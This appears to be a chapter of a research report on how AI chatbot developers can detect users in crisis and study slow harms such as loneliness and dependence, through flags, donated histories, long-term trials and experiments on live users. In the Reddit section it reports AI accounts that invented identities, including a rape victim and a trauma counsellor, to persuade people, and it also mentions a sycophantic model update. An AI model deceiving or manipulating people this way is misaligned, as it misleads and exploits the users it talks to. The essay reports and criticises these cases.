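Emergencies can also build up across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes chats that seem harmless separately but together suggest a risk of suicide or violence. A model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy,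 so some probably misdescribe the user. They cover only self-harm and violence, so they wouldn't reveal that someone was slowly losing confidence in their own judgement.

### From keeping no records to calling the police

| Option | What it can detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No logs, or encrypted chat that the developer can't read | Only what users choose to report | Almost nothing |
| Aggregate statistics | Changes in how common a topic or behaviour is | Little, unless private details slip into the summaries |
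| Linked histories, with a code in place of the name | Slow changes in the same person | Months of private life, if someone works out whose code it is |
| Donated histories | Slow changes in people who volunteer | The donor's chats, including details about friends and family who never agreed |
| Automated flags on individuals | Possible emergencies | A record that ties a person to a suspected crisis or crime |
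| Human review | Whether a flag is right | Private conversations, to strangers |
| Referral to parents, police or others | Nothing new, but it lets someone act | The user's situation, to people who may have power over them |

Without logs, an assistant can still give a distressed user the number of a crisis line, but the developer can't learn whether such responses work. The hypothetical hospital group might insist on keeping no logs, because doctors' questions contain details about patients. The hospitals would then have to watch for slow changes themselves.

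Aggregate statistics aren't completely safe either. A minimum cluster size, for example, gives little protection against an attacker who can open enough accounts to fill a cluster with their own conversations.

Flags, review and referral suit emergencies, but the developer can detect slow harms without linking every user's chat history. If 1% of the invented assistant's 10 million users came to depend on it for emotional support, a random sample of 100,000 users would include about 1,000 of them, which is plenty to notice the change. The developer could leave the other 9.9 million users' chats unlinked.

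A developer can also look for failures by the model instead of signs of trouble in the user. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations for responses that served users badly, including some that users apparently couldn't perceive as failures. A developer can count and fix such failures without keeping a list of troubled users.

### What a model can infer from anonymised histories

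Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much removing names and personal statements from a linked history protects people. They analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age, gender and country. Before any filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their messages.

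A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. The same model used the remaining messages to predict each user's age bracket, gender and country. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions about a group that are correct with the share of its members the model identifies, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Language model |
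|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model identified a user's country or gender correctly, it had usually reached that answer within the first 5% of the history. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it assigned about half of the Pakistani users to other countries, often the US or UK. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

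These categories are broad, and some are easy to guess, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. The study shows that deleting what people say about themselves leaves many clues, though not that anyone could identify a user by name from their history. Stronger models would probably find more clues. Zaman and Garimella therefore recommend controlled access and binding agreements against profiling, rather than relying on filters.

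The errors also matter for monitoring. A developer that used this model to check how older users were doing would have found no older users, and might have concluded that none were in trouble.

### Histories that people donate

When users donate their conversation histories, researchers get long records with consent. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the US. The data covered July to October 2025 and included more than 1.1 million prompts, without direct identifiers. In about 84,000 conversations on money and health, the researchers looked for users repeating a request or asking for clarification, which can suggest that an answer was hard to follow.

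A single complete history can also be informative. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all the chats of a man who had spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. Adler found several previously unknown facts about the case.

The main weakness of donated conversations is that they may include too few from people in crisis. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a group of 2,626 would contain about four of them. People in crisis may also be especially unlikely to volunteer, and those who have died can't. The journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, wants OpenAI to let researchers study deceased users' conversations, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. This would fill a gap in the data, but researchers couldn't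 ask those users for permission, and their chats often describe living people.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for a long time OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first estimates. Platformer converted these rates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The last column applies the same rates to the invented assistant.

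| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | ChatGPT users | Invented assistant's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to the assistant | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15,000 |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

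### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the invented assistant's developer builds a detector for suicidal planning. It catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. With 0.15% of 10 million users at risk, the weekly results are:

True flags = 0.90 × 15,000 = 13,500

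False flags = 0.01 × 9,985,000 = 99,850

Share of flags that are right = 13,500 / 113,350 ≈ 12%

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the work would take about 9,400 hours a week, or roughly 236 full-time staff. The next table shows that a more precise detector would greatly reduce this workload, assuming it still catches 90% of the people at risk. Making a detector stricter usually means missing more of them.

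| Share of other users wrongly flagged | False flags per week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,850 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 9,985 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 93% |

False flags also accumulate. If the 1% fell on users at random each week, about 41% of people who were never at risk would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same people, such as nurses and crime novelists, would probably be flagged repeatedly.

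Errors are less of a problem if the developer only wants a total. If it has measured the detector's error rates, it can correct for them. Here the detector flags 1.1335% of users, so the estimated share at risk is:

(1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

This correction can't show which flags are false. It is also sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the detector flagged 0.9% of harmless users instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean that 0.26% of users were at risk.

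### From a flag to a referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, including patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about acute distress, but they can't read the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

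There is good reason to doubt that this process works reliably. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in the parental alerts.

Many more people read chats mainly to improve the product than to find people in danger. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's responses to real users. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Part of the contractors' work is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which should benefit users, but it still means that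 strangers read their private conversations.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of the victims were at a school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

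O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether to refer it. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI only banned the account. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

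Survivors and victims' families give a different account in lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The suits allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive blamed in the suits was involved in the decision, and rejected the claim that the people responsible don't prioritise safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the failure to report the account.

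British Columbia also sued in September. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without those conversations, the public can't judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

In both versions of events, OpenAI noticed the danger signs months in advance, so better detection of the first account would not have changed much. The dispute is over what the company did next. The ban may even have left OpenAI knowing less, since the company failed to recognise the same person on the second account.

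O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account under its current criteria, which allow for users who never mention a target, means or timing. Under looser criteria, the police will also be sent to more people who were not planning an attack. If 10 of the invented assistant's 10 million users were planning one, a detector with the error rates above would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. Human review would remove most of the false flags, but to judge whether the criteria are right, someone would have to count the similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone.

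### Confidentiality and intervention

Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else will find out. Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If people like her expect the developer to report them, they may tell no one, and monitoring would then detect fewer of the people at risk. Suppose 20% of the 15,000 users at risk stopped mentioning suicide. The detector would find 10,800 people instead of 13,500, while the number of false flags would hardly change. The assistant would also have no cue to offer a crisis line to the 3,000 who stayed silent.

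But Rottenberg's case can also support intervention. She did confide, and nobody who could have helped her in person learned of it. Therapists break confidentiality in some emergencies, and many people still talk to them. Users' present openness may also rest on a misunderstanding. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea that contractors read them. A developer can't count on users staying open once they find out.

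Intervention is easiest to defend when someone seems about to kill. A mistaken police visit is bad, but the people involved can usually recover from it. OpenAI responded, as Seek Your Sounds reported after the attack, that enforcing its rules too aggressively can cause distress, for example when police arrive at a user's home. The risk is greater if that user is already unwell. Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others, as they did when the model in Zaman and Garimella's study guessed users' age and gender.

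It seems sensible to match the response to the reliability of the flag. If only 12% of flags are right, the assistant can still offer a crisis line, because an unnecessary offer does little harm. Adults can choose in advance who would hear about a crisis by naming a trusted contact, a feature OpenAI announced in April 2026. Calling the police requires human review and much stronger evidence. In each case, the developer should tell users beforehand what it might do.

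With slow harms, the developer has much less reason to identify anyone. If many users stop checking the assistant's answers, the remedy is to change the assistant for all of them. The developer can detect this change in behavior by linking each user's conversations over time, using only a sample of users and no names.

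## Following users in long-term trials

A developer that links each sampled user's conversations over time can see how their use changes, but it can't tell from the logs whether they have become lonelier or whether the assistant is the cause. A long-term trial can answer both questions because researchers assign people at random to different conditions, follow them for weeks or months, and measure outcomes outside the chat, such as loneliness.

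### What to randomise

| What researchers assign | What the comparison measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Whether one version affects people differently from another | Harm that every version causes equally |
| The amount of use | Whether extra time with the assistant does harm | Differences in what people use it for |
| Abstention | What changes when existing users stop | Losses that don't reverse during the trial, such as forgotten skills |

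The model's behaviour is the easiest thing for a developer to vary in a long-term trial, because the trial then resembles an A/B test with more surveys. The amount of use is harder to control, because people ignore limits and being required to chat for an hour differs from choosing to.

Researchers can also introduce new users to a chatbot and compare them with people who do something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no overall effect on social health. Such trials will become harder to run as fewer people are new to AI.

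### Comparing versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that compared nine ways of using ChatGPT. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set non-personal topic for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

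Among people who chatted for the same length of time, those using either of the two voices finished 0.03–0.04 points less lonely than those using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and it faded among people who chatted longer. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended chat, but less emotional dependence.

Controlling for time spent chatting also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because the engaging voice itself led people to chat longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical voice users. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

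Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, more precisely varied a single trait, how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its answers in one direction. By adding or subtracting different amounts, they made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and full of simulated emotion. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

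In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer that tested only one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder than users of the cold ones when each week's conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern.

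Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between warm and cold versions was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

To see what repeated use adds, the researchers also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the model once and answered another survey about a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of use as after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from those who sign up for a single chat.

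### Taking the assistant away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants, much as economists had earlier paid people to leave Facebook. One group stopped for 14 days and the other for one day. Because both groups gave up something, participants were less likely to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device.

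Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Working time, emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the likely explanation is that the assistant had replaced some contact with other people. About 8% of the two-week group's comments on their social lives described asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example asking relatives for recipes.

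The result is plausible but fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3. Their p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial this precise would find a significant reduction only about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 0.09. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 0.10. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and those who expected a break from AI to help may have reported that it did. The trial excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed some of the most dependent users.

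### Following the same people for a year

None of these trials lasted a year. *Living with AI Companions*, the follow-up survey of Character.AI users, covers a longer period but did not assign participants to different conditions. Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, and to share more personal information with them. Spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link between sustained use and lower well-being.

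The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether chatbots had replaced some of that time or people who had lost touch with friends had turned to chatbots. They also couldn't see how Character.AI had changed its models or rules during the year.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chatted longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the analysis adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. This finding is correlational because the researchers randomised only the type of chat, and participants chose how long to spend on it.

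Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up during the trial, which makes each of them 0.5 points lonelier. Sixty of these 100 become heavy users, compared with 180 of the other 900. A quarter of the heavy users have then been through a break-up, but only about 5% of the light users. The heavy users finish about 0.1 points lonelier on average than the light users, although the chatbot has made nobody lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because the break-ups happened later.

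The abstention trial offers a rough test of whether each extra hour with an assistant makes people lonelier. If it did, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but they gained no more than lighter users. This is only weak evidence against harm from time spent, because participants estimated their own use and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. People who had held an account for longer gained more, which is consistent with a harm that builds up slowly, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

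The evidence for displacement is somewhat stronger. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. The UK trial found no effect of warmth on social health, but this doesn't contradict displacement, because the warm and cold versions took up about the same amount of people's time.

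The studies' findings differ more clearly on well-being. Zhao and colleagues found no change in general well-being, while the Character.AI survey linked sustained use to lower well-being. Harm may take longer than a few weeks to appear, or unhappy people may keep using companion chatbots for longer. A year-long randomised trial could distinguish these explanations.

The effect of personal conversations is also unclear. In the MIT and OpenAI trial they reduced emotional dependence, but in the UK trial they increased reliance on the AI. One reason may be that the first trial compared personal conversations with open-ended chat and the second compared them with policy debates.

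### What to measure, and for how long

All four studies used standard questionnaires about loneliness or well-being, which makes their results easier to compare. Zhao and colleagues also surveyed participants briefly on most days about how many people they had met, which relies less on memory than a survey at the end. Saying goodbye in the UK trial took participants time, so choosing to do it revealed more than a questionnaire answer would.

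None of the four studies tested whether people still checked answers or could manage without the assistant. The developer of the invented assistant could add such a test cheaply. Every three months, it could give participants ten answers, three containing errors, and count how many errors they find. The hospital group could ask doctors to write a discharge letter without help. These tests would detect a loss of skill that the doctors had not noticed.

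A trial has to continue after the novelty of what it tests has worn off. In the UK trial, people were still tiring of the warm versions in the fourth week. Some effects also appear late. In the abstention trial, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, but only in the survey two weeks after the trial ended. Six months to a year seems a more sensible minimum for trials studying the loss of skills or friendships.

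### How many people a trial needs

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, set out the standard formula for comparing two equal groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, it comes to about:

n = 16/d² people per group

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting an effect of 0.1, about what the abstention trial found, requires 1,600 people in each group to finish the trial. If only 37% return, as in the Character.AI survey, the researchers must recruit about 4,300 per group.

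Measuring everyone before the trial lowers these numbers. Much of the variation in final loneliness existed at the start, because lonely people tend to stay lonelier than others. If the analysis uses each person's first score to predict the last one, it has less unexplained variation to deal with. With a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the formula becomes:

n = (16/d²) × (1 − ρ²)

Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 across 20 medical trials, and the table assumes the same value. This correlation cuts the required sample by a quarter, while a correlation of 0.70 would cut it by about half. Subtracting the first score from the last is less efficient and saves nothing at a correlation of 0.50.

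| Effect (d) | Finishers per group, final survey only | Finishers per group, with a first survey | Recruits per group with a first survey, if 37% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | 133 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 300 | 810 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 3,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 4,800 | 12,970 |

The correlation weakens as the surveys get further apart, so a year-long trial saves less than a four-week one. A developer can still recruit and pay for this many participants. Two groups of 4,300 are less than 0.1% of the hypothetical assistant's users. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 for completing their study. At that rate, 3,200 finishers would cost $320,000, though a year of surveys would probably require higher payments.

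### People who drop out

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who leave, but not for differences between those who leave and those who stay. In the abstention trial, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey. The one-day group had less reason to stay, since its bonus was about $6, compared with $80 for the two-week group. Suppose the one-day group's dropouts had become 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, while the two-week group's dropouts were typical of their group. Including all the dropouts would lower the one-day group's average loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations (0.26 × 0.4), which would cancel the effect. Zhao and colleagues' results changed little when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this weighting can correct only for traits they had measured.

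The Character.AI survey lost most of its participants because about 60% had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers could no longer contact them. Of those still on the site, roughly 92% answered. Researchers could avoid much of this loss by asking for an email address at the start, though this would make participants less anonymous.

People who returned had lower well-being at the start than those who didn't, and had used the chatbots less intensively. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that estimate to the main analysis. One predictor was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which affects whether someone returns but probably has little to do with well-being. The correction can still fail if people left for reasons the first survey didn't capture, such as a crisis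 during the year.

Payment also affects who stays. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, paid people for each part of a five-week study so that anyone who left kept what they had earned, and about 25% dropped out. The UK trial paid bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who had started the chats finished. A large bonus at the end might keep more people, but it would pressure unhappy participants to continue.

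Researchers should keep tracking participants who stop following the instructions. Fang and colleagues excluded participants who skipped three daily tasks in a row or wrote very little. If text bored more people than voice did, the remaining text users would be unusually enthusiastic, and the randomly assigned groups would no longer be comparable.

### Whether results arrive in time

Developers may replace a model while researchers are still studying it. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own copy of an open-weight model, which no company could update during the trial. But the model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer could instead keep participants on one version of its own model, but this would have the same drawbacks as a holdout group.

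If the developer instead updates the model for both groups on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the result becomes an average over several versions. The developer should record which version each person used and enrol new participants every few months. It can then check whether people who started with a later version respond differently.

Publishing a trial's results takes much longer than running the trial. The UK study began in April 2025 and appeared that December. The abstention study took six months from its first participants to publication, and the Character.AI study took two years. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 fifteen months after GPT-4o, but updated GPT-4o twice within about a month in spring 2025. In 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview. A four-week trial can fit between major releases, but its published results will often describe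 a model that has since changed. A year-long trial will almost certainly outlast the version it started with.

Results are more likely to hold for later models if they concern something that many versions share. People may ask an assistant instead of a friend because it is always available, and a new model is unlikely to change that. The UK results may also carry over, because they describe the effects of a trait, relationship-seeking, rather than a particular product. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for this trait and placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on their scale from −1 to 1. Attachment peaked at about 0.5, and newer models scored higher than older ones. A developer could score a new model the same way before release, without waiting for another trial. The developer would have to assume that a given level of relationship-seeking affects people the same way when the model is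 more capable, which a new four-week trial could test.

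## The ethics of experimenting on live users

People in long-term trials agree to take part. A developer can often get results faster, and from far more people, by changing the system for some of its ordinary users and comparing them with the rest. Those users haven't agreed to be studied and may never learn that they were. Two such experiments, one run by a company and the other by a university team, caused a public outcry.

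### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe two parallel experiments. In one, Facebook hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and in the other, some that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words, so the researchers did not read any posts.

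People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 40,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. The experiment measured words rather than feelings, so it is weak evidence that anyone's mood changed.

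Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two researchers were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment. Cornell's review board decided that it didn't need to review the work because Hancock had access only to results, according to a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. But EPIC, a US privacy organisation, points out that the policy at the time did not mention research. Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. The company replied that users had consented whether or not the policy used the word, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

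The public learned of the experiment when the paper appeared in June 2014, almost two and a half years after it took place. Privacy advocates asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and Kramer apologised. In July Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback* reported one view that a university review board would probably have approved the experiment. If so, a review might have mainly changed what Facebook told users, with less effect on how it altered their feeds.

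### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million users. People post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from language models that saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands'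 Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, but invented life stories still got through. AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience.

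Personalised AI replies earned deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human replies. The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. This comparison is shaky because the team did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and it dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they had since been deleted. Readers also can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from false claims of experience. Comparing the two AI rates is fairer, since the team assigned posts to those conditions at random, and it shows almost no gain from profiling people.

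A faculty ethics committee reviewed the experiment, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding. The forum's moderators wrote in their announcement *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

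The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, and on April 26 they told users about the experiment. They wrote that they would have refused permission and that people did not come to the forum to be experimented on. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

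Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers had defended their work by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They then apologised (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

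Some of the harm fell on people who never received an AI reply. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots. Consent from each poster would not have solved that problem, which is one reason to ask for the moderators' consent as well.

### Why a product test needs less approval

US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, generally require ethics review and informed consent, with exceptions for low-risk work. Relias Media's *Special Report* explains that these rules did not bind Facebook because it received no federal research funding and wasn't seeking approval for a medical product. The Cornell researchers' involvement made the case less clear.

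Academic oversight has gaps too. Swiss law on human research covers studies of disease and of how the body is built and works. Whether the law applies depends on a study's aim rather than its methods, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to the faculty's ethics committee. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a study of persuasion, even one that could distress someone as much as a medical study.

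A company can make the same change to an assistant that a university team would and call it a product test. OpenAI, for instance, tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users before releasing it. Companies can set up their own reviews, as Facebook did later in 2014, but they choose the reviewers and can ignore their advice.

Criticizing companies that publish experiments on their users gives companies a reason to keep their results secret. Facebook was criticized after it published its results, but a company that ran the same test without publishing would probably have avoided criticism. The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's report that attacking Facebook could lead companies to do such research in secret.

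### The case for testing on some users first

Developers often change their systems, and they are not generally expected to ask each user first. If the developer of a hypothetical assistant with 10 million users releases an untested update to everyone, it puts all of them at risk. If it tries the update on 1% of them first, it puts only 100,000 at risk. It is hard to see why the trial should require consent if the full release doesn't.

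Many people nevertheless object more to testing two policies against each other than to adopting either one untested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when inserting catheters. The director can print the steps on the back of doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one of the two and compare infections. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than adopting either policy for everyone. The pattern held in several other settings and among relevant professionals.

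Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in the same year that averaging ratings could produce this result even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 4 out of 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3, but the experiment averages 2 if everyone rates it the same as the policy they like less. Meyer's team then asked the same people to rate all three options, and some still rated the experiment below both policies. So part of the aversion seems real, though the original averages may overstate it.

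The argument works only if both versions would be acceptable for everyone and the developer might otherwise release either one. The Zurich experiment fails this condition, because no sensible policy would have filled the forum with fake abuse survivors. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. The company already filtered every feed and described the work as a test of whether emotional posts were more engaging, but it probably wouldn't have hidden friends' happy posts from everyone.

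### Consent, vulnerable users and publication

People who sign up for an assistant expect the developer to change it in ways that make it more useful, but they haven't agreed to tests of how easily it can alter their beliefs. A line in the terms of service isn't enough to establish consent, since hardly anyone reads it. Asking for consent to every small change would be unworkable, so the developer should ask when a test measures the assistant's influence on users or when one version is likely to leave them worse off.

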